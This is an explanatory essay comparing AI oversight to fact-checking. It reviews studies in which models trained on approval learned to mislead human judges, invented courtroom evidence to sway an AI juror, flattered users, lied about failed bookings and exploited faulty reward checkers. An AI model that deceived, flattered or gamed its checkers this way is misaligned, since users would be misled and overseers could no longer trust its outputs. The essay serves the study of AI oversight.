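Fact-checking has a blind spot of this sort. Jennifer Allen and colleagues, in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), studied 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that circulated on Facebook early in the American vaccine rollout. They tested 130 headlines in randomized experiments, used the results to predict how much each link would discourage vaccination, and multiplied that by its number of views. By this estimate, vaccine-sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged content did. CIDRAP gives the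 reductions as 2.28 percentage points per user for unflagged content and 0.05 for flagged content.

The flagged links were more harmful per view, but few people saw them. They received 0.3 per cent of 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). One headline from a respected news outlet, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article under that headline reported that the cause of death was uncertain.

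This shows that content which escapes a fact-checker's verdict can do most of the harm, but not that the verdicts caused anyone to write it. The outlet may simply have wanted clicks, and fact-checkers may never have examined many of the unflagged links. Evidence from Twitter doesn't show speakers learning to pass a check either. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine-sceptical communities' share of the sampled tweets rose from about 25 to 60 per cent after Twitter introduced its moderation policies. Their posts became more openly sceptical, whereas a model trained against a moderator would have drifted towards whatever the moderator let through. Twitter was also removing posts and suspending accounts, so the result may be weak evidence about the effect of fact-checks alone.

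Human speakers and AI models can both end up favouring whatever passes, but the pressure on a model is much stronger and works much faster. A typical training run in Lyu and colleagues' study used 76,800 verdicts and took about five hours, while a politician might face a few dozen fact-checks in a career. A politician can also ignore a bad rating, and has voters, donors, colleagues and sometimes convictions to consider. The model in that study had no source of reward other than the checker. In practice, developers combine several kinds of training, and much of what a model knows comes from text that no overseer judged, so the pressure to satisfy a checker is usually more mixed with other influences than in these experiments.

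The speed of adaptation determines how long a measurement of the checker stays valid. If speakers take years to adapt, fact-checkers have time to notice the new trick and start looking for it. A model can change its mistakes within a single training run, so the checker's accuracy measured at the start may be wrong by the end. Jain and colleagues got their good results on answers that nobody had optimized against their raters, so those results can't be assumed to hold for answers optimized that way.

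### Keeping some checkers out of training

Nobody trains politicians on fact-checkers' verdicts, so those verdicts remain a fairly independent test. AI developers can partly recreate this independence by using some checkers for training and reserving others to judge the finished model.

An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses a simple calculation to show the benefit of keeping a test out of training. Suppose 10 per cent of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended, and a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only after training and discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 pass, so a model that passes is 50 per cent likely to be aligned. If the developer instead trains the models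 to pass, and they can easily learn to do so without becoming aligned, nearly all of them pass and only about 10 per cent of those are aligned.

The calculation assumes that some of the methods work. A commenter on the post objected that the methods may well succeed or fail together. If none of them works, each attempt still has a 10 per cent chance of passing by mistake. The chance that a misaligned model has passed is then above 50 per cent after seven attempts and 90 per cent after 22.

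Repeated use also makes a held-out checker less reliable in another way. Developers usually build on earlier versions that scored well, so the held-out scores begin to influence development. Keeping the best of 20 versions brings back the selection problem. If true quality and the checker's error vary equally across versions, half of the winner's apparent lead is, on average, error. The post accepts that developers can overfit to a held-out test but argues that in practice this is a much smaller problem than training on it directly. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some checks are more useful in training and others in reserve, so a developer has to decide which ones to give up as independent tests.

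One possible compromise is to use a trusted checker occasionally during training. Egashira and colleagues used their perfect checker on every tenth training step, which largely fixed the runs that had stopped improving too early. The runs that had collapsed needed it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct work, so the faulty checker kept approving everything.

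Held-out checkers can also show when exploitation begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a model throughout training with both the checker that trains it and a stronger one that doesn't. A constant bias in either checker would shift all its scores equally, so it can't explain why one checker's scores rise while the other's fall. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a held-out panel of three AI judges to check a model trained on medical questions. A weaker AI judge had trained the model by marking its answers against lists of criteria. Among the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit at each stage, the share that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

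The panel was useful because it did not make all of the training judge's mistakes, but it used the same lists of criteria, which had gaps. When Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare answers without the lists, the judges rated the original model above the one trained with the stronger judge. The extra training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a held-out judge was no help, because a model trained against one set of AI judges learned to write answers that also fooled the held-out one.

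## Experiments on training AI to win human approval

A few researchers have measured how training AI to win approval affects people's judgement or opinions, rather than relying only on automated checkers. In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran the same kind of test on ChatGPT users.

### Wrong answers that people accepted more often

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks and paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. The reading task used stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

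The training rewarded estimated human approval instead of rewarding correctness directly. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments in the same task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. No comparable data existed for programming, so the researchers first watched how people check programs. People wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between the full set of tests and human verdicts.

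Thirty-five people experienced in close reading judged the arguments. They had the story on screen and three minutes per question. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
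|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 on programming. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model failing on different questions. The judges hadn't stopped trying either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Depending on the set-up, between 71 and 90 per cent of judges made more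 errors on the trained model's answers.

The judges' comments suggest that training made wrong answers harder to detect. Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. For instance, an argument for answer A might drift into supporting B. After training, these arguments were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs had become harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed all four tests its judge wrote, and the judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests.

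As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less. The damage therefore came from rewarding human approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A reward model that never received the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this study and began by rerunning the reading task, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track). At first they reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team had released already answered B to 88.5 per cent of questions.

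The reason was in the code, which cut off each story after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, with none of the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The model in training could seldom work out the right answer and would have received little reward for finding it, but it could still increase its reward by making its arguments sound better.

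The three then repaired the set-up for one case, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and made the model argue before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original run it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing on questions with two options.

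To find out how much the story mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but withheld the story again, as in the original study. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the story. Because accuracy did not fall, they conclude that reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, had already disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing story, because the story was missing here too. Their definition is also narrow, since it excludes a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance. Such a model may have become more convincing without becoming more correct, which is what the original study reported. Only human judges could show whether that happened here, and the reanalysis did not repeat the human study.

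The reanalysis also left out the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise, while the 72 per cent came from the other reward model. Neither reward model was given the story, so there is little reason to trust the 24.1 points as an estimate for ordinary RLHF, but nobody has measured what the figure would be with the story restored. For programming, the reanalysis examined the code without retraining anything. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have pushed it towards dense, hard-to-read programs. These faults are milder because most descriptions were complete and the reward came from running real tests, so the 18.3-point rise on programming is the more reliable of the two results.

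The original authors replied that the restriction was deliberate. They said that real raters have little time to consult long texts, and that the human judges in an earlier study on the same stories had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other kinds of help, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. An appendix to the paper does omit the story from its list of the reward models' inputs. But it also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it, so a reader could not have learned of the restriction from the appendix.

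Neither side disputes that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory and say that it has already happened in commercial products. They doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens in a standard training pipeline. Their doubt is well founded, because a developer who noticed that the reward model wasn't receiving the story would add it. With superhuman AI, however, it may be impossible to supply the missing information. If no rater can follow the reasoning that would settle a question, a reward model trained on their ratings is in much the same position as one that never received the story.

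### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

Nobody has found a comparable fault in a much larger study of persuasion, though its goal was different. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with an AI model that tried to persuade them of a given position, and they rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

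In one part of the study, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the AI wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant received the one the reward model scored highest. This is a mild form of optimization, because it selects among a model's replies without changing the model.

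With two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, selection made the conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With commercial models such as GPT-4o, the gain in persuasion averaged only 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 checkable claims in the study. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Neither the model nor the fact-checkers helped select the replies, so their ratings were a held-out test.

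Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. Across all conditions, each additional claim, accurate or not, was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. After controlling for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict persuasion.

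Falsehoods may therefore be a by-product of making more claims. A version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation under most instructions, but more than 25 when told to argue with facts and evidence, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. This explanation works less well for the reward model. Using it to select replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, which would account for about 0.35 points at the average rate per claim, so most of the 2.32 points must have come from something else in the replies.

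If false claims add nothing to persuasion, developers should be able to remove them without making a model much less persuasive. One result suggests they can, since training the open models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and did not detectably change persuasiveness. But falsehoods that are only a by-product of training are still a problem for an overseer, because training can produce more of them even when no one asked for them and no part of the reward targets them.

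### Training a prosecutor on the juror's belief

In a study from October 2026 that put much more pressure on the model, false claims did go along with greater persuasion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a game from the records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model plays the prosecutor. It receives a list of the evidence and has three rounds to convince a juror that the defendant is guilty. The juror is another AI model, which can't see the list and rates after each round how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

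The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format. It was instructed to be honest, but its reward did not depend on honesty. One "stubborn" juror started with its belief at 10 per cent and was instructed to update reluctantly. After 100 training steps against this juror, the prosecutor raised the juror's belief by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 for the smaller of the two main models and 37 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In the trial of two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in evidence and surveillance video from a pub.

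By the end of training, the smaller model used false information in 73 per cent of games against a neutral juror, who began at 50 per cent, and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. The model had more to gain from inventing evidence when the juror was more sceptical, because the juror had no way to check it.

The results probably differ from those of the political conversations because the prosecutor has fewer true facts to use. An AI model arguing about housing policy can draw on an enormous number, whereas the prosecutor has a short list, and some of the facts on it help the defence. Wei and colleagues found that the tactics most strongly associated with a rise in belief included false information, distortion of real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Logical argument was also among them, but the reward did not distinguish it from the others.

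The model learned something more complicated than lying. The researchers gave it made-up claims about the case and asked whether each was true. The further its training had gone, the more often it said the same claims were true. They then trained it to recognize fabrications, which it learned to do almost perfectly, but it kept using misaligned tactics about as often as before.

Instructions that listed forbidden tactics helped at first, as did a round of training on honest example speeches, but both effects faded once the model was again rewarded for belief alone. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden tactic worked better and cut the number of these tactics by more than half. The best compromise combined the penalty and the instructions with honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. But the penalty reduced coercive tactics more than false or distorted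 evidence, and it limited the gain in persuasiveness. Without the stronger model's examples, training with the penalty increased the juror's shift in belief by only about 27 per cent over its starting level, compared with at least 75 per cent for training on belief alone.

The main limitation is that no human sat on the jury. The paper acknowledges that an AI juror may not respond as people do, and this one had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A human juror might have questioned footage of a pub from before 1913.

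### Flattery, users and paid raters

People also reward answers for agreeing with them. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested whether reward models encourage it, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

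Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the correction, and less common on the rest, as the general theory of selection predicts. A reward model learned from human preferences can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, and this one scored the correction higher on most of the questions. Nevertheless, a model was more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before it.

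On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

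Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers, and later called that the wrong decision. Its user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured whether the model had become better at what it had just been trained to do. The expert testers were closer to an independent check.

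OpenAI's update is the clearest sign that the mechanism operates outside the laboratory, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, calls its explanation an early assessment, and gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became.

The episode also concerns users, who differ from paid raters in ways that matter here. A user is usually rating a reply to their own question, about their own beliefs or plans, and the model has read everything they wrote. A paid rater is normally a stranger to the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model can therefore learn only those tricks that work on paid raters in general, while with users it can adapt to the individual. (Micah Carroll, who co-led that study, is also one of the three authors of the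 reanalysis.)

Their experiments show how far such adaptation can go, though AI models played the users. In one set, simulated users described a harmful habit or temptation to a chatbot, and only 2 per cent of them would reward it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to recognize that 2 per cent from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. It looked no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than before training.

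Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the same person writes the question and rates the answers than when someone else rates them. Someone who writes a question based on a misconception probably shares it, and will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. This would be another reason to keep the two kinds of feedback separate, but they have not tested the prediction.

Fact-checkers are more like paid raters in this respect. Politicians seek the approval of voters, and a PolitiFact rater judges their claims on behalf of others. This independence protects a rater from being flattered, but it doesn't give the rater the knowledge to tell whether an answer is true.

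### What the judge could not see

The same AI model served as juror and auditor in the Old Bailey study. As juror, it saw only the prosecutor's claims, and its average belief in the stubborn condition rose to about 96 per cent. As auditor, it had the list of evidence and instructions to look for inventions, and it found the six or more fabricated claims per game. Human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of its verdicts on forbidden tactics in a sample of 30 games. The auditor's instructions must explain part of its success, but no instruction could have enabled the juror to notice that a handwritten note was missing from a list it had never received. The penalty worked because it made the reward depend partly on the auditor's check against that list.

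The reading experiments fit the same pattern. When the reward model had no access to the story, training improved the arguments but left accuracy at chance. When it had the whole story, accuracy rose by 23 points, although the reward still came from a model of human preferences that could have been exploited. The human judges were in between. They had the story, but it was 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. They had three minutes, so the story could offer them only limited protection against being misled.

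Sycophancy is an exception because it doesn't depend on hidden evidence. ChatGPT's users could see all of the flattery, and many of the questions in Shapira and colleagues' study were trivia that anyone could look up. A judge who prefers agreement will reward sycophancy even when the truth is easy to find. Fabrication, by contrast, wins approval mainly when the judge has to take the speaker's word for something.

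FactCheck.org's reporters also lacked the decisive files in the case of the ten children, and they withheld their verdict. The Old Bailey juror, however, had instructions to accept whatever evidence it heard about. A training judge that gave no credit for unverifiable claims would remove much of the incentive to invent them. But it would also deny credit to true claims it could not verify, and a superhuman AI might make many of those.

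Showing the judge something that was hidden may also lead the AI to manipulate people in a different way. In another of Williams and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot tried to book tickets for simulated users, and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A judge could catch the original lie by checking a record of the booking, but would need other information to decide whether the trip was a good idea.

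## Why the overseer's error rate is hard to know

Wen and colleagues had the right answers to compare their judges' verdicts with, so they could show that the judges were making more mistakes. Without those answers, they would have seen only that approval had gone up. Fact-checking is a good model for AI oversight only if errors are discovered, and even professional fact-checkers can't say how often they are wrong.

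### What is known about fact-checkers' errors

No one has a list of correct verdicts to score fact-checkers against, so researchers compare fact-checkers with one another. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that 749 of 11,639 checks by Snopes, a site that covers rumours as well as politics, dealt with claims PolitiFact had also checked. The two sites gave the same rating in 69.6 per cent of these cases. When the researchers read the other 228, they found that most of the ratings differed because the sites used different rating scales, emphasised different things, or checked claims that were similar but not identical. For example, Snopes rated it False that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 per cent pay rise, while PolitiFact chose Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. The researchers counted only one real contradiction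 among the 749.

In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) found that PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False". An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for the two sites' ratings. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. By contrast, American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports 95 to 100 per cent agreement among three fact-checkers on campaign advertisements from 2008 and 2012, though some comparisons cover only a handful of claims.

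Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* that the way to find out whether fact-checkers are accurate is "to check and compare the fact-checkers". That works only if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers sort claims into true and false, each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 98 per cent agreement would mean that each is right about 99 per cent of the time, assuming they do better than guessing. But if both rely on the same mistaken source, they will agree and both be wrong.

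In September 2020 PolitiFact dismissed as debunked a claim by a guest on Tucker Carlson's television programme that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Its sources included researchers who said the virus could not have been manipulated. PolitiFact withdrew the check in May 2021, explaining in an editor's note on *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (2020) that this assertion was now more widely disputed. Another site that consulted the same researchers in 2020 would probably have reached the same verdict, and a study of agreement between fact-checkers would have counted the match in both sites' favour.

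In the case of the ten children, a later review produced figures that anyone could compare with the original claim. Nothing comparable had settled the origin of the virus when PolitiFact changed its verdict to "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". A list of corrections therefore mixes the errors that somebody noticed with verdicts that became doubtful, and can't be turned into an error rate.

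Fact-checkers at least publish their verdicts, and a politician whose claim is rated False has a strong reason to look for a mistake in the rating. A rater's verdict on one of 50,000 AI answers normally stays inside the company, and no one outside has a reason to contest it.

### One equation with three unknowns

An overseer can always count how many answers it accepted. That share depends on three quantities:

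acceptance = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Here p is the share of answers that are right, s is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Very different overseers can accept the same share of all answers. All three in this table accept 80 per cent.

| | p | s | f | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
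| Lenient checker, weaker model | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 29% |
| Checker that accepts four in five at random | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |

A million more verdicts would make the 80 per cent figure more precise but would not show which row is correct.

A developer who knows s and f can calculate p = (acceptance − f) / (s − f). But those rates can change during training. In the earlier example of misused sources, training raised the approval rate from 62 to 80 per cent without making the model more accurate. A developer who kept using the checker's old rates, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, would wrongly calculate that the model's accuracy had risen from 60 to 86 per cent.

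The usual way to estimate s and f is to have people label some of the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to describe an AI judge that flags a model's failures. Its method estimates all three unknowns together from a small set of answers labelled by both people and the judge and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. Restricting the judge's error rates to ranges that fit the small set made the estimates more accurate. The best version had up to about 30 per cent less squared error than the strongest alternative. The method still needs the small set, and it assumes the human labels are correct.

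Asking raters to compare answers, as RLHF usually does, leaves a similar ambiguity. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, consider AI judges that favour elaborate answers. Leaving aside the order in which the judge sees the answers, the chance that it prefers A to B depends on

(q(A) − q(B)) + c·(x(A) − x(B)),

where q is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the strength of the judge's preference for elaboration. Now add any number to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract the same number from c. The two changes cancel, so every predicted comparison stays the same. The judge may be biased towards elaborate answers, or elaborate answers may really be better, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real AI judges, where collecting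 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the bias.

The researchers could see the effect of the bias because they had built the answers themselves from true and false statements. Each set had 30 answers, five of them fully correct. A ranking based on a small Llama model's verdicts put, on average, only half of the fully correct answers in its top five. Correcting the ranking on the assumption that elaboration was unrelated to quality raised that share to 82 per cent. The assumption was true here because the researchers had designed the answers that way. On two other datasets, where longer answers tended to be better, the same correction made the rankings worse.

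Xu and colleagues found a way to measure such a bias without trusted labels. They show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so any preference between the two must be bias. This works for length because anyone can pad an answer without changing whether it is true. The equivalent test for truth would turn a correct answer into a false one, which requires someone who knows the original was correct.

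### Planting errors

Researchers can measure an overseer's false-positive rate directly by giving it answers known to be wrong and counting how many it accepts. Huang and colleagues tested their specialists similarly, with claims hidden in research reports.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for such tests in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Some of the flawed solutions are mistakes that AI models made on questions chosen because they caused errors. Experts wrote others, or asked a model to insert a flaw and then reviewed the result. Most of the flawed solutions come with an expert's account of where or how they go wrong, so researchers can check whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. One group of programming examples consists of arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program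 but misidentify the bug. A judge who accepts such an argument may still reach the wrong verdict on another program.

Planted errors may not resemble the errors a model actually makes, and this is their main weakness. Someone who tested the checker from the earlier example with a hundred wrong dates would miss its blind spot. They would report a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent before training and 65 per cent afterwards. Using the model's own mistakes gives a more realistic mix, but experts must first recognize them as mistakes.

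Measuring an overseer's error rate requires examples with known errors, which are laborious to produce even when experts can check them. Recchia and colleagues' reviewers marked only 222 of 319 medical examples and 120 of 192 Lojban examples as reliable enough to use. Nobody can plant an error that only a superhuman AI would make and be sure that it is really an error.

### Borrowing the experts' answers

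The sandwich design that Bridgers described goes back to a 2021 proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it into a research programme in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In their version, ordinary people try to get reliable answers from a model without help from experts, who only judge the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give sound medical advice, and may not consult a clinician or the medical literature.

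For a first test, Bowman and colleagues used exam questions from many subjects and questions about long stories that participants had only five minutes to answer. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did about 10 percentage points better than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points better than they had done unaided. The study was small, with five people on each task and 100 questions, and it used existing answer keys in place of experts.

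The researchers excluded one of the five participants from each group's results because that person had beaten the model working alone. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84 per cent unaided, compared with 57 per cent for the other four. The exclusion was reasonable because the design requires participants who know less than the model. But the design also requires experts who know more than the model, and nobody could fill that role if the model were a superhuman AI.

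Bowman and colleagues hope that repeated success on the first attempt, across many tasks and increasingly capable models, will eventually justify relying on a method where no expert can check the results. This is a sensible way to gain confidence, and engineers also test bridges below the loads that would break them. But engineers have a theory of how steel behaves under greater loads. Without a comparable theory for oversight, experiments on tasks up to expert level can't show whether a method will keep working above that level or soon fail.

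### Auditing at random

In staged tests, planted errors may be unrealistic, and an AI system may recognize the test and behave differently. Auditing ordinary work avoids both problems. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen answers that the overseer accepted and finds nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of accepted answers were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below about 1 per cent. After n checks without an error, this limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks.

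This calculation assumes that the checks are independent. Xu and colleagues also tested a procedure that uses at least ten trusted labels to decide whether correcting a judge's bias will help. It never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, which would suggest a rate of harmful approvals below 0.05 per cent if the decisions were independent. They claim only that the rate is at most 6 per cent, presumably because the decisions drew on much the same material.

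The auditor must also be able to recognize the overseer's errors. If the auditor notices only a share d of them, n checks that turn up no errors put an upper bound of about 3/(n·d) on the overseer's error rate. With 300 checks and an auditor who spots one error in five, the bound is 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for an auditor who spots every error. The audit gives no bound for a kind of error that the auditor never spots. And d is as hard to know as the overseer's error rate, because measuring it requires someone who can find the errors that the auditor missed.

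### Why AI judges save few labels

All these methods depend on trusted labels, which are slow and expensive to produce. It is cheaper to let an AI judge label everything and use a few expert labels to correct the resulting estimate. For example, if a judge passes 85 per cent of a model's answers, but passes 5 percentage points more than experts do on a small sample that both have labelled, the corrected estimate is 80 per cent. This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, but its precision depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts'.

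Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much such corrections can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With right-or-wrong scoring and random sampling, no unbiased method can stretch the expert labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²).

They then showed that if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two. To get the precision of 1,000 expert labels, a developer still needs at least 500, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

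Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge assesses 900 of the 1,000 correctly. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and the formula gives a factor of 1.8. If the judge instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, the factor falls to about 1.25. When wrong answers are rarer than the judge's mistakes, the judge's verdicts contain little information about how many answers are wrong.

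In experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, using a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. The theorem allows larger reductions where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model could in principle cut the labels needed to a tenth. Dorner and colleagues also point out that their result applies to human crowdworkers whose verdicts stand in for those of experts.

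Without the correction, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks other models against its own answers. One model gets those 80 right and five more, and another gets those 80 right and 15 more. The judge gives the first model 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and the second only 85, though their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues proved that the ranking is always reversed on such questions when every model is right wherever the judge is. They also showed that a judge whose verdicts are 95 per cent correct can put a model's score five points too high or too low, so two models would have to differ by more than ten points for their ranking to be safe.

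### When the answer key is wrong

Experts' answers can contain mistakes too, and those mistakes matter more when the AI is very capable. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert on the subject could solve a typical problem in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, gave the right final answer to 49.

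Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers as wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Two of the questions also had not fully specified their conventions, so the researchers adjusted the marking to allow for the different choices the models had made.

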